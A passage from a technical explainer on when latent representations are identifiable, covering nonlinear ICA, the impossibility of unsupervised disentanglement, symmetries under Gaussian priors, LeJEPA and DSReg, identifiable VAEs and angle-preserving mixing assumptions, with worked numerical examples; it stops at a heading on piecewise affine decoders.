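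These codes are independent and uniform, like a and b, and together they determine the image. A disc at (0.3, 0.4) has the code (0.20, 0.59). Moving it right to (0.4, 0.4) changes the code to (0.25, 0.50), so a purely horizontal movement changes both latents. Requiring independence rules out the raw pair of distance and angle, but not the distance paired with a suitably adjusted angle.

The starting function can be almost anything, and each choice gives another solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues add in their review that we can then give each code any distribution we like by passing it through the inverse of that distribution's cumulative distribution function. Knowing the exact distribution of every source therefore doesn't make the solution unique either.

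A second way to produce solutions is to rearrange an independent code. Suppose the codes are uniformly distributed over the unit square, and h is an invertible map of the square onto itself that preserves area. Then h preserves the uniform distribution, so the new codes are also uniform and independent. One example is a twist, which rotates each point within 0.5 of the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre and shrinks smoothly to zero at distance 0.5. Each thin ring around the centre turns in place, so areas do not change. If the rotation near the centre is 90 degrees anticlockwise, the code (0.6, 0.5) becomes (0.5, 0.6), while codes near the corners of the square stay the same. Two solutions can therefore agree on some inputs and differ on others.

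Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that nonlinear ICA always has infinitely many solutions if nothing restricts the mixing function. Their proof, reviewed in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (Gresele, Rubenstein and colleagues, 2019), first builds a code that is uniform on the unit cube, using a recursive version of the Darmois construction. It then composes that code with measure-preserving maps of the cube to generate the other solutions.

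A counting argument by Lin, also described in the textbook, suggests why linearity made such a difference. Near any data point, a smooth mixing function can be approximated by a matrix. For two sources, ignoring their scales, that matrix has two unknowns, and independence gives one equation at each point. In a linear mixture, the matrix is the same everywhere, so a second point can provide the missing equation. In a nonlinear mixture, the second point has its own matrix, which adds two more unknowns. Gaussian sources leave the matrix undetermined even in the linear case, because the second derivatives of a Gaussian log density are constant and the second point therefore gives the same equation as the first.

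### The impossibility theorem for disentanglement

Machine-learning researchers studied the same problem under the name disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if each latent follows a single factor behind the data, such as an object's size or position, so that changing one factor changes one latent. Learning such a representation means identifying the factors up to reordering and coordinate-wise maps. In the late 2010s, many groups tried to do this from unlabelled images by encouraging the latents to be independent.

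Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that statistical independence cannot fix the latent space of an arbitrary generative model. For any prior over two or more latents whose density is a product of individual densities, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one almost everywhere. A model with the transformed latents and a compensating decoder generates the same images with the same probabilities. A method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two models, so whatever representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

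*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) describes a map that mixes independent latents without changing their joint distribution, even when they are not Gaussian. The map converts each latent to a standard Gaussian using cumulative distribution functions, rotates the result, and converts each coordinate back. For uniform latents and a 45-degree rotation, the code (0.84, 0.50) becomes (1, 0), then (0.71, 0.71), and finally (0.76, 0.76). The rotation preserves the Gaussian distribution, so the complete map preserves the original one. If no entry of the rotation matrix is zero, every new latent depends on every old one, as the theorem requires.

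The theorem covers only priors with independent coordinates, but later work found that the problem extends to other priors. In the same 2021 paper, Gresele and colleagues point out that the Darmois recipe produces independent latents even if the true sources are dependent, so finding independent latents is no evidence that the data came from independent factors. Replacing independence with some other fixed prior does not help either, because we can map that prior to a uniform distribution on the cube, apply a twist, and map back, which mixes the latents but preserves the prior.

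### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello and colleagues also tested the six methods in practice. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder (VAE), which encodes each image as a Gaussian distribution over latents and decodes a random draw from it. Training penalises departures from a fixed prior, and the variants adjust or extend this penalty to make the latents more independent. The researchers trained each method at six penalty strengths with 50 seeds on seven image data sets, for a total of 12,600 models. All had ten latents and the same architecture. The factors behind the images were known, so the researchers could score each model's disentanglement with six metrics.

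On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed. A good seed with a poor penalty strength often scored higher than a bad seed with a good penalty strength. Reordering the latents or flipping their signs does not change how disentangled a representation is, so large differences in score between seeds mean that the latents differed in more than order and sign.

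There was no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error and other scores that need no labels showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Settings that had scored best on one data set and metric, when reused there with a new seed, matched or beat a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials. When both the data set and the metric changed, the figure fell to 54.9%, only slightly better than chance.

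Researchers usually represent an image by the mean of its latent distribution, and the penalties did not even make the dimensions of that mean independent. The penalties mostly act on random draws from the distribution. As the penalty grew stronger, the dimensions of the draws generally became less correlated but those of the means became more correlated, except in one method that penalises correlations between the dimensions of the mean directly.

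These percentages describe small VAEs from 2018 and may not apply to later models, although the theorem does not depend on a model's size or age. The percentages also depend on the metric used to measure disentanglement. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that the metrics do not always agree and differ systematically.

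### What the biases of real networks can rescue

The usual reply is that these results allow any invertible function, while a real network learns some functions far more readily than others. Training may therefore never find some mathematically valid reparameterisations of the latent space. Locatello and colleagues make this point themselves and say their theorem does not rule out success in practice.

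An experiment in the 2001 textbook supports the reply. A randomly initialised neural network mixed eight non-Gaussian sources into 20 noisy signals. Linear ICA recovered the sources with a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.7 decibels, meaning that the error was almost as strong as the signal. A neural network trained with a Bayesian method that favours simple explanations reached 17.3 decibels, a signal about 54 times as strong as the error. The theory of independence did not guarantee this result. But the model's assumptions suited the task unusually well, because a similar network had produced the data and the model was given the number of sources.

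Mathematicians have since studied which restrictions on the mixing function make independence sufficient to identify the sources. Buchholz and colleagues prove that independence identifies them, up to trivial changes, if the mixing function preserves angles locally and at most one source is Gaussian (two sources need slightly different conditions). For a larger class of functions, in which changes in different sources move the data in perpendicular directions, they prove only a weaker, local form of identifiability. They note that several studies found that VAE training pushes decoders towards this larger class. That may explain why VAEs often recover meaningful factors even though their objective does not guarantee it.

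Requiring the decoder to preserve volume does not make the sources identifiable, even in the local sense. The twist shows why for uniform latents. It preserves area, so composing it with an area-preserving decoder gives another area-preserving decoder that produces the same data from different latents.

Locatello and colleagues distinguish a bias in the model, which leads training to a particular set of solutions, from a matching property of the data, which makes those solutions the true ones. A strong model bias can provide statistical identifiability, but structural identifiability also requires the matching property of the data. PCA, for instance, returned stable axes for the discs that matched neither size nor brightness. The VAE study did not achieve even statistical identifiability, since the seed still had a large effect on the scores.

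The reply therefore gives a reason to look for meaningful latents in a trained network, but not to assume that independent latents are the true factors. An unlabelled collection of separate images cannot show which latents are the true factors, because the competing models assign the same probability to every image. Hyvärinen, in *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, limits the 1999 result to data without temporal structure. In a time series, the sources must also be independent of one another's past values, which excludes many of the alternative codes. Most identifiability theorems since then either restrict the mixing function or use extra information, such as time order, labels or a second view of the same scene.

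## Symmetries that remain under a Gaussian prior

Many models specify the full distribution of their latents instead of requiring only independence. The usual choice is a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction. VAEs use it as their prior, and some self-supervised methods push an encoder's outputs towards it. This fixes the position and scale of the latent space, because shifting the latents would change their mean and doubling them would change their variance. Every rotation still preserves the distribution, as do infinitely many nonlinear maps.

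### Gaussian coordinates and Gaussian vectors

A latent vector can have Gaussian coordinates without being jointly Gaussian. For example, if z₁ is standard Gaussian and a fair coin toss decides whether z₂ equals z₁ or −z₁, then each coordinate is standard Gaussian and the two are uncorrelated, but every point lies on one of two diagonal lines. The vector follows an isotropic Gaussian (one with the same spread in every direction) only if the coordinates are also independent. Equivalently, its projection onto every direction must be standard Gaussian. In the example, the projection onto either diagonal is 0 half the time, so it is not Gaussian.

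Both requirements concern the latents of the whole data set. A VAE also encodes each image as a Gaussian, but that Gaussian expresses uncertainty about one image. Averaging these Gaussians over all images can produce a distribution of almost any shape.

Requiring the whole vector to follow the Gaussian prior still allows every rotation, as the Gaussian exception in linear ICA showed. It also allows rotations by an angle that varies with the distance r from the origin, like the twist of the unit square. Suppose we turn every point anticlockwise by πr/2 radians. The point (1, 0) turns by 90 degrees to (0, 1), and (2, 0) turns by 180 degrees to (−2, 0), so the distance between them grows from 1 to √5. The distribution does not change, because each circle around the origin turns in place and has the same density all the way round.

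This twist loses no information, but it turns straight lines through the origin into spirals. The best linear read-out of the original coordinates from the twisted ones recovers only about 32% of their variance. With more latents there are more such maps, because the angle can also depend on latents outside the plane of rotation. For example, a disc's brightness could set the angle by which its two position coordinates are rotated.

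Other priors with independent coordinates have corresponding symmetries, because we can convert the latents to Gaussians as before, apply a rotation or a twist, and convert back. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a uniform or heavy-tailed one therefore keeps the rotations but makes most of them nonlinear.

### Which maps survive

Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe exactly which maps remain. Their generative model consists of a set of allowed decoders and a set of allowed latent distributions. A map of the latent space is an indeterminacy transformation if and only if it meets two conditions:

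- It results from running one allowed decoder forwards and another backwards.
- It turns one allowed latent distribution into another.

The theorem assumes that different latents always give different outputs, that all decoders have the same range, and that noise does not hide differences between the distributions they produce. If the prior is fixed, the second condition means that the map preserves the prior. The table applies the theorem to four models.

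| Model | Allowed decoders | Allowed latent distributions | Surviving maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor analysis | Linear | Standard Gaussian only | Orthogonal maps |
| Linear ICA | Linear | Any independent, non-Gaussian | Reordering and rescaling |
| VAE with an unrestricted decoder | Any invertible | Standard Gaussian only | All Gaussian-preserving maps |
| Triangular flow | Triangular and increasing | Any one fixed positive density | Identity only |

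Factor analysis is a classical model with Gaussian latents. Its prior fixes their variances, so they cannot be rescaled as the sources can in linear ICA, where the source distributions can vary.

The third row undermines a popular demonstration of disentanglement, in which researchers encode an image, shift one latent by various amounts and decode the results. Xi and Bloem-Reddy show that two equivalent models produce the same pictures for every image, latent and shift only if the map between their latent spaces is a translation. Every nonzero translation changes a fixed Gaussian, so the pictures generally depend on which of the equivalent models training produced.

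In a triangular decoder, the first output depends only on the first latent, the second output on the first two latents, and so on, and each output increases with its own latent. Inverting or composing such maps gives maps of the same form, and the identity is the only map of this form that leaves a given distribution unchanged. Two fits with the same prior therefore agree on every latent. But the model needs as many latents as observed variables, and the latents depend on the order of those variables, as in the Darmois construction, so they need not be the true factors even though they are reproducible.

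Data from several known environments can also remove the remaining freedom to reparameterise the latents, even with an unrestricted decoder. Suppose the latents of one batch of images have mean (0, 0) and those of another have mean (1, 0), both with unit variance, and that we fix these two distributions before training. Any reparameterisation that is still allowed must preserve both Gaussians. It therefore preserves the ratio of the second density to the first, exp(z₁ − ½), and so leaves z₁ unchanged. A third batch with mean (0, 1) fixes z₂ in the same way. Uniqueness again depends on the modeller's choice of means. Identifiable VAEs learn these distributions from the data, which leaves more freedom.

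### Why variational autoencoders choose axes anyway

According to the theorem, nothing in the data can favour one rotation of the latents over another in a VAE with a standard Gaussian prior. Trained VAEs nevertheless often align their latents with particular directions, because training maximises a lower bound on the log probability of the data rather than the log probability itself. For each image, the gap between the two measures how far the encoder's Gaussian is from the exact posterior, which is the distribution of the latents given that image and the current decoder. The usual encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent but no correlations between latents, and this restriction distinguishes the latent axes from other directions.

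Suppose a decoder multiplies the first latent by 3 and the second by 1, then adds noise of variance 1 to both outputs. The exact posterior variances are 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, with no correlation, so the encoder can match the posterior perfectly. If the latents are rotated by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the probability of each data point is unchanged, but the latents become correlated in the posterior, and the encoder can produce only uncorrelated ones. Its best approximation has variance 1/6 for both latents. This lowers the variational bound by ½ ln 1.8, or about 0.29, for every data point, so training favours the unrotated solution.

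The unequal variances break the rotational symmetry. If the decoder multiplied both latents by 3, the posterior would be a circle, and a rotation would carry no penalty.

In a VAE with a linear decoder, this preference aligns the latents with the principal components of the data if those components have different variances. With a nonlinear decoder, a similar argument applies approximately around each data point, which helps explain why VAE training favours decoders in which changing different latents moves the output in perpendicular directions.

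This preference comes from the encoder's restriction to uncorrelated Gaussians, and an encoder that could also output correlations would lose it. The preferred axes also don't have to match the true factors, as the principal components of the discs' size and brightness showed. When two directions affect the images about equally, the preference between rotations is weak, which may be one reason the seed mattered so much in Locatello and colleagues' experiments.

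### How paired views rule out the nonlinear maps

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that a Gaussian constraint can determine the latents up to an orthogonal map if the training data come in pairs. LeJEPA is a self-supervised method that trains an encoder without a decoder. Each training example has two related views, such as nearby frames of a video or two altered copies of a photograph. Training pulls the latents of the two views together, while a penalty called SIGReg pushes the latents of the whole data set towards an isotropic Gaussian. Without such a penalty, the encoder could make all pairs agree by mapping every input to the same point.

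Let g be the unknown process that turns the true latents z into data, f the encoder, and h = f∘g the resulting map from true to learned latents. In its ideal form, LeJEPA minimises

L(h) = E‖h(z′) − h(z)‖², subject to h(z) following a standard Gaussian,

where z and z′ are the true latents of the two views. Klindt and colleagues assume that:

- the true latents are independent, and each changes independently of the others;
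- both views have the same distribution;
- each new value z′ᵢ is a function of zᵢ plus independent noise.

The main theorem also requires the N true latents to be standard Gaussian and to follow the rule z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is fresh standard Gaussian noise and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that is the same for every latent. The encoder has N outputs and is flexible enough to undo g.

Suppose a video shows a disc that drifts back towards the centre while random kicks push it around. If ρ = 0.9, a disc 2 units right of the centre in one view is on average 1.8 units right of it in the next, with a standard deviation of 0.44.

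The constraint fixes the variance of every learned latent at 1, so L(h) equals 2N minus twice the sum of the correlations between hᵢ(z) and hᵢ(z′). Minimising L(h) therefore means finding functions of the true latents that are as correlated as possible between the two views.

Hermite polynomials make these correlations easy to calculate. The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. They are uncorrelated with one another when z is standard Gaussian, and any function of z with mean 0 and finite variance is a weighted sum of such polynomials. Given z, the average value of z′² − 1 is

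ρ²z² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(z² − 1),

so the quadratic part keeps a correlation of ρ² between views. In general, the part of degree d keeps a correlation of ρᵈ. For ρ = 0.9, the linear, quadratic and cubic parts correlate at 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Products of different latents follow the same rule, with z₁z₂ counting as quadratic.

If a learned latent has a share wₖ of its variance in its degree-k part, its correlation between views is w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …. The shares add up to 1, so this sum reaches its maximum, ρ, only when w₁ = 1, which makes the latent a linear function of z. The loss is therefore at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and only linear maps reach that value. The Gaussian constraint then makes the matrix of the linear map orthogonal, so h(z) = Qz. The learned latents also change from one view to the other by the same rule as the true ones.

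The earlier twist satisfies the Gaussian constraint, but its loss is higher than a rotation's. Only 32% of its variance is linear. The twist maps opposite points to opposite points, so it has no quadratic part, and the other 68% is cubic or higher. For ρ = 0.9, the correlation between views is therefore at most 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.9³, or about 0.78. This makes the loss in two dimensions at least 0.87, compared with 0.4 for a rotation.

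The proof requires the true latents to be Gaussian, but the learned latents only need mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. Methods that penalise only correlations and unequal variances, such as VICReg, therefore have the same guarantee when the assumptions hold.

### Why the true latents must be Gaussian

Linear ICA fails for Gaussian sources, whereas the LeJEPA result depends on them. The two are compatible because linear ICA is used to recover the axes of a mixture already assumed to be linear, while LeJEPA removes the nonlinear part of the mixture and leaves the axes undetermined.

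Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. If the constraint is only on means, variances and correlations, and every optimal encoder is linear in the true latents, then those latents must be Gaussian. The proof treats each latent as a continuous-time process with constant noise strength K and density p. The function φ of the latent that stays correlated longest satisfies

(K/p)(pφ′)′ = −λφ

for some positive λ. If φ(z) = z, this becomes K(log p)′ = −λz, so log p is quadratic and p is Gaussian. For other distributions, the longest-lasting function is still monotonic but curved, so the encoder recovers a distorted version of the latent.

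In discrete time, the linear rule must be assumed separately, even when the latents are Gaussian. For example, each latent could first change sign if it lies between −1 and 1, and then follow the linear rule with ρ. This process satisfies the three general assumptions and preserves the Gaussian distribution, but the functions that stay correlated longest are different from those under the linear rule alone. Klindt and colleagues show, however, that any continuous diffusion with Gaussian latents and constant noise must follow the linear rule.

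A second proof in the same paper covers latents with any distribution, provided that h must reproduce that distribution. It assumes that h is smooth and invertible and that the random changes between views are very small, in which case the loss measures the average squared amount by which h stretches small distances. Under these conditions, the maps with the lowest loss preserve all distances. Non-Gaussian latents are therefore less of a problem if we know their distribution and can use it as the target, but in practice nobody knows it.

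The latents must also change at similar rates. Suppose a disc's horizontal position a has ρ = 0.99 and its vertical position b has ρ = 0.9. Then a² − 1 has a correlation of 0.98 between views, which is higher than b's. An encoder with two outputs, constrained only in their variances and correlations, does best by outputting a and a rescaled a² − 1, so it does not encode the vertical position. Klindt and colleagues observed this kind of substitution in an experiment. To avoid it, the smallest ρ must exceed the square of the largest.

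### Imperfect training

Real training reaches neither the minimum loss nor an exact Gaussian. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds 2(1 − ρ) times the total variance of the learned latents. Let ε be the distance between their covariance matrix and the identity, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some orthogonal matrix Q satisfies

E‖h(z) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)².

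The first term bounds the nonlinear part of h, and the second bounds how far the linear part is from orthogonal. For ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.009 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.05 and the bound is 0.06. For ρ = 0.99 and the same errors, the bound is 0.71. Nonlinearity is harder to detect when the views are nearly identical, because the linear and quadratic parts then have almost the same correlation.

### Where recovery worked and where it failed

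Klindt and colleagues tested the theorem on two Gaussian latents with four nonlinear mixing functions. One of these turns each point by πr, twice the angle of the earlier twist. The resulting data are already Gaussian, so an encoder that leaves them unchanged satisfies the constraint, and the twist is detectable only from the pairs. LeJEPA recovered the latents up to an orthogonal map for all four functions. The best settings in a search gave a linear R² above 0.96, meaning a linear read-out of the learned latents explained over 96% of the variance of the true ones. R² fell to about 0 when the Gaussian penalty and agreement between views had equal weights.

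In larger simulations, R² stayed above 0.999 for up to 2,048 latents, compared with 0.73 to 0.78 for a linear read-out of the raw data. The encoder had the same architecture as the inverse of the mixing function, so these runs tested the objective rather than whether an ordinary network could undo the mixing. With 4,096 latents and 256 examples per training batch, R² dropped to 0.66, but recovered to 0.999 with batches of 1,024. The researchers attribute the drop to using batches smaller than the number of latents. That can't be the whole explanation, because batches of 256 were enough for 2,048 latents and batches of 1,024 were enough for 4,096.

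InfoNCE, a method that pulls paired views together and pushes other pairs apart, did much worse, with R² between 0.56 and 0.73 for 64 or more latents. Klindt and colleagues attribute this to a fixed setting that made its similarity scores vanish numerically.

Recovery was best for the Gaussian among latent distributions ranging from heavy-tailed to nearly uniform, as the converse predicts. SIGReg handled heavy tails better than VICReg did.

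They also trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew pairs of joint angles according to the theorem's rule, R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. With pairs from the recorded movements of a trained controller, the joint angles never linearly explained more than half of the variance of the learned latents. For consecutive frames, the learned latents predicted the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.71 but the wrist angle no better than a constant guess. For frames eight steps apart, R² was 0.80 for the shoulder and 0.78 for the wrist. The experiment does not isolate the effect of non-Gaussian latents, because the recordings also break other assumptions, as the joints move at different rates and the shoulder can turn full circle.

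The number of encoder outputs also matters. With eight true latents and four outputs, the encoder kept a four-dimensional subspace almost intact and lost the rest. With more outputs than true latents, the extra outputs sometimes collapsed and sometimes became nonlinear functions of the true latents.

The true latents of natural photographs are unknown. Linear probes predicted annotated image properties more accurately on average from a LeJEPA encoder trained on ImageNet (0.677, with chance at 0.5) than from the other encoders tested, but this result cannot confirm that the theorem's assumptions hold for photographs.

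### What a rotation does to planning and control

The remaining orthogonal map does not affect some uses of the latents. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the planning objective depends only on quantities that rotations preserve, such as the distance to a goal, then planning with the learned latents gives the same actions as planning with the true ones. In the robot-arm test, they drew straight lines between start and goal in the latent space and looked up the nearest images. Encoders trained on Gaussian pairs gave almost straight paths in the true joint angles, while those trained on the controller's movements gave longer, curved paths.

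A rotation causes more trouble when someone wants to change one factor without changing the others. If one of a robot's latents mixes the positions of a cup and a knife, a command that changes only that latent will move both.

### Using dependencies to find the axes

LeJEPA's objective cannot determine the remaining rotation, because rotating all the latents changes neither their distribution nor the distances between paired views. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) instead examines how the observations depend on the latents. It defines a latent's footprint as the set of observed variables, such as pixels, that the latent affects with positive probability.

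Suppose latent a affects pixels 1 and 2, and latent b affects only pixel 3, which makes three dependencies. If we rotate the latents by 45 degrees, both (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 affect all three pixels, which makes six. Dependency-sparsity regularisation (DSReg) chooses the rotation with the fewest dependencies.

Zheng and colleagues prove that this recovers every true latent up to a signed permutation under three assumptions. The encoder must already recover the latents up to an orthogonal map, no two latents may have the same footprint, and dependencies must not cancel when the latents are mixed. Footprints can overlap, and one can contain another. For example, the overall brightness of an image may affect every pixel while the colour of one object affects only a few. Several earlier theorems based on sparse dependencies exclude this case.

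Cancellation is a problem when observations are linear in the latents. If x₁ = a + b and x₂ = b, there are three dependencies. After a 45-degree rotation, x₁ depends only on (a + b)/√2 and x₂ depends on both new latents. The total is still three, so counting dependencies cannot identify the original axes. If x₁ = a + sin b, its rate of change with b varies while its rate of change with a stays constant. No fixed mixture can make the two rates cancel everywhere, so the rotation becomes detectable. In simulations that blended linear and nonlinear observations, a nonlinear share of about 10% was enough for good recovery.

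DSReg runs after the encoder has finished training. It selects data points and fits a small linear regression around each one to estimate how the observations change with the learned latents. It then searches for the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these estimated effects, which is easier to optimise than a count. In a test with exact effects instead of estimates, this substitute gave an average correlation of 0.90 between each true latent and its matched learned one, although the theorem's own criterion would have found the exact axes. Standard methods that use only the latents, including PCA and linear ICA, scored 0.62 to 0.64 in that test, no better than applying no rotation.

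Zheng and colleagues also tested DSReg on 3DShapes, a set of rendered scenes that vary in six factors, which they chose so that their latents were Gaussian. The average matched correlation rose from 0.640 to 0.921, while the share of variance that a linear read-out could recover stayed at 0.861 because rotations do not change it. On dSprites, a set of still images of simple shapes that vary in form, size, orientation and position, LeJEPA recovered only about 53% of the variance linearly. DSReg reached a correlation of only about 0.60 there, because a rotation cannot supply what the encoder failed to recover.

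DSReg therefore inherits all the assumptions of the LeJEPA theorem and adds its own, including that the individual coordinates of the observations already carry some structure. Replacing the pixels with random mixtures of pixels would violate this assumption, because every latent would then have almost the same footprint. Even with raw pixels, two latents can have identical footprints. Moving a disc horizontally or vertically can change any pixel in the image, so the theorem cannot separate the disc's two position latents. In simulations with two such latents, DSReg recovered the plane that contained them but not the axes within it. All tests of DSReg so far use simulated or rendered data.

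## Assumptions that reduce the freedom to relabelling and rescaling

Some theorems about recovering sources from a nonlinear mixture assume that the distribution of the sources changes in an observable way, for example between recording sessions. Others restrict the mixing function. The strongest results identify the sources up to reordering and a separate rescaling of each one, though in some the rescaling can be nonlinear.

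### Why a change in variance reveals a rotation

Suppose two independent Gaussian sources s₁ and s₂ have variance 1, and we rotate them by 45 degrees (with a reflection, which makes no difference here):

y₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2, y₂ = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

The covariance of y₁ and y₂ is half the difference between the source variances, which is 0 because both variances are 1. The rotated latents are therefore independent too, and the rotation cannot be detected from the data. Now suppose that s₁ has variance 4 in a second condition, while s₂ still has variance 1. The covariance becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Both rotated latents have variance (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, so their correlation is 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A model that requires independent latents in both conditions therefore rules out the rotated latents.

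For a rotation by any other angle θ, the covariance in the second condition is 3 sin θ cos θ, up to sign. It is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations only reorder the sources and flip signs. This argument requires the two variances to change by different factors. If both rise to 4, or if only the means change, every rotation still gives uncorrelated latents.

### The identifiable variational autoencoder

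Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, applied this idea to nonlinear mixtures. Their identifiable VAE (iVAE) has a prior that depends on an observed variable u, such as a class label or the time segment of a recording. The decoder f can be any function that gives different outputs for different latents. Given u, the latents are independent, and each has a density from an exponential family:

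p(zᵢ | u) = [Qᵢ(zᵢ)/Zᵢ(u)] exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u)).

The functions T, called sufficient statistics, are the same in every condition. Only their coefficients λ and Z, which makes the density integrate to 1, depend on u. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the statistics are z and z², with coefficients μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). A neural network learns the coefficients for each u.

The central assumption is that u changes the sources in enough different ways. With n latents and k statistics for each, there must be nk + 1 values of u such that subtracting the first coefficient vector from the other nk gives linearly independent vectors. Two Gaussian sources that change only in variance need three values of u, for example ones that give variances (1, 1), (4, 1) and (1, 4). Five Gaussian sources that change in both mean and variance need eleven.

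The proof works by comparing conditions. Without noise, the density of a data point is the density of its latent vector multiplied by a factor for how much f stretches or squeezes space there. This factor is the same in every condition, so it cancels when we divide the density in one condition by the density in another. The logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the statistics plus a constant. Two models that fit the data perfectly must agree on this ratio at every data point, and nk such comparisons give enough linear equations to conclude that

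T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c,

where z and z̃ are the latents that the two models assign to the same data point, and A is an invertible matrix. This removes the unknown nonlinear mixing between latents, apart from A.

If each latent has at least two statistics, or one that is not monotonic, such as z², then under mild smoothness conditions A must match each latent's statistics with those of a single latent in the other model. The latents are then identifiable up to reordering and coordinate-wise maps. For Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change, these maps are rescalings and shifts, because under any other map z and z² would not both be combinations of z̃ and z̃². If only the means change, the single statistic is z, which is monotonic, so rotations remain possible.

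Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with five sources and 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. They measured recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which matches each true source with one learned latent and averages the absolute correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover the sources. The simulated data satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment tested the training method rather than the assumptions. The guarantee also requires unlimited data, an encoder that can express the exact posterior, and training that reaches the optimum.

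### Time, multiple views and interventions

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) suggests using the time segment, the past of a time series, or the sound that accompanies an image as the observed variable u. The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of x and u from pairs in which u has been shuffled. The theorem does not assume exponential families, but it requires 2n + 1 values of u with sufficiently varied effects on the source densities. It identifies the sources up to reordering and an invertible map of each coordinate.

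When u is the past of a stationary Gaussian series, it affects only the mean of the next value, which is again the exceptional case. Sources with different autocorrelations can still be separated, but LeJEPA's theorem assumes equal autocorrelations, so it determines the sources only up to a rotation.

*Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) describes two other kinds of extra information. With several views of a scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading, an encoder can be trained to extract the factors they share, but this identifies those factors only as a block. With interventions, an experimenter changes one factor at a time, and the resulting shift in the data helps isolate that factor. Some of these methods allow the factors to influence one another rather than assuming independence.

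### Mixing functions that preserve angles

If no such extra information is available, we can restrict the mixing function instead. Buchholz and colleagues show that if the mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves angles locally, any two solutions are related by a conformal map of the latent space. In three or more dimensions, Liouville's theorem on conformal maps limits these to rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform scaling, possibly combined with an inversion, which sends points near some centre far away and distant points close to it. Requiring the latents to be independent, with at most one Gaussian, rules out the inversion and all rotations that mix them. This leaves a signed permutation, a shift and one scale factor shared by all latents.

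The restriction to angle-preserving maps excludes the twist from earlier sections, because turning neighbouring rings by different amounts changes angles. It is less severe than Liouville's theorem suggests, because there are far more pixels than latents and the surface that the images form in pixel space can curve in many ways.

The disc images satisfy the assumption almost exactly if the discs have slightly blurred edges and stay within the frame. Moving a disc slightly to the right changes the image as much as moving it the same distance upwards, and the two vectors of pixel changes are perpendicular. The theorem for two sources requires the density of each source to be positive and finite throughout a bounded interval, which holds for uniformly distributed positions. Horizontal and vertical position are therefore identifiable here, although DSReg could not separate them.

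### Independent mechanism analysis

Gresele and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which they call independent mechanism analysis (IMA). Small changes in different sources must move the data in perpendicular directions, but not necessarily by equal amounts. They argue that the effects of different sources are unlikely to be tuned to each other, and that two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually almost perpendicular.

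They measure violations with a contrast function. If J is the matrix whose columns ∂f/∂sᵢ describe the effects of the sources, then the contrast at one point is

c = Σᵢ log‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log|det J|.

The first term is the log volume of a rectangular box whose sides have the columns' lengths, and the second is the log volume of the slanted box that the columns span. The contrast is log √2, or about 0.35, for columns (1, 0) and (1, 1), and 0 for perpendicular columns. Reordering the sources or transforming each one separately does not change the contrast.

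Gresele and colleagues prove that every Darmois solution has a positive average contrast if the observed variables are dependent. They also exclude the map that converts latents to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back, provided that the true mixing is conformal and the rotation mixes at least one non-Gaussian source with others. The code built earlier from a disc's distance and adjusted angle also fails the test, but only where the disc is more than distance 1 from the corner. Up to that distance, the two latents move the disc in perpendicular directions. Beyond it, changing the first latent while the second stays fixed no longer moves the disc along a straight line through the corner.

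No one has proved that IMA generally leaves only reordering and coordinate-wise maps, and there are exceptions. One exception is a disc whose horizontal and vertical positions are independent Gaussians with the same variance, centred on the middle of a large image. Its distance from the middle and its angle are also independent, and both pairs of latents produce perpendicular changes. Buchholz and colleagues show that similar ambiguities exist whenever rotation leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. They conjecture that typical cases are identifiable, but prove only that no solution can be deformed smoothly into others while staying fixed near the boundary of the source space.

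Real factors can also violate the assumption. Enlarging a disc and brightening it both add light near its edge, so the two changes are not perpendicular.

### Piecewise affine decoders with a mixture prior

A network with ReLU units divides its input space into regions and applies a single affine map in each. Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information*, combine such a decoder with a Gaussian mixture prior. Neither the number of clusters nor the cluster each data point came from needs to be known.

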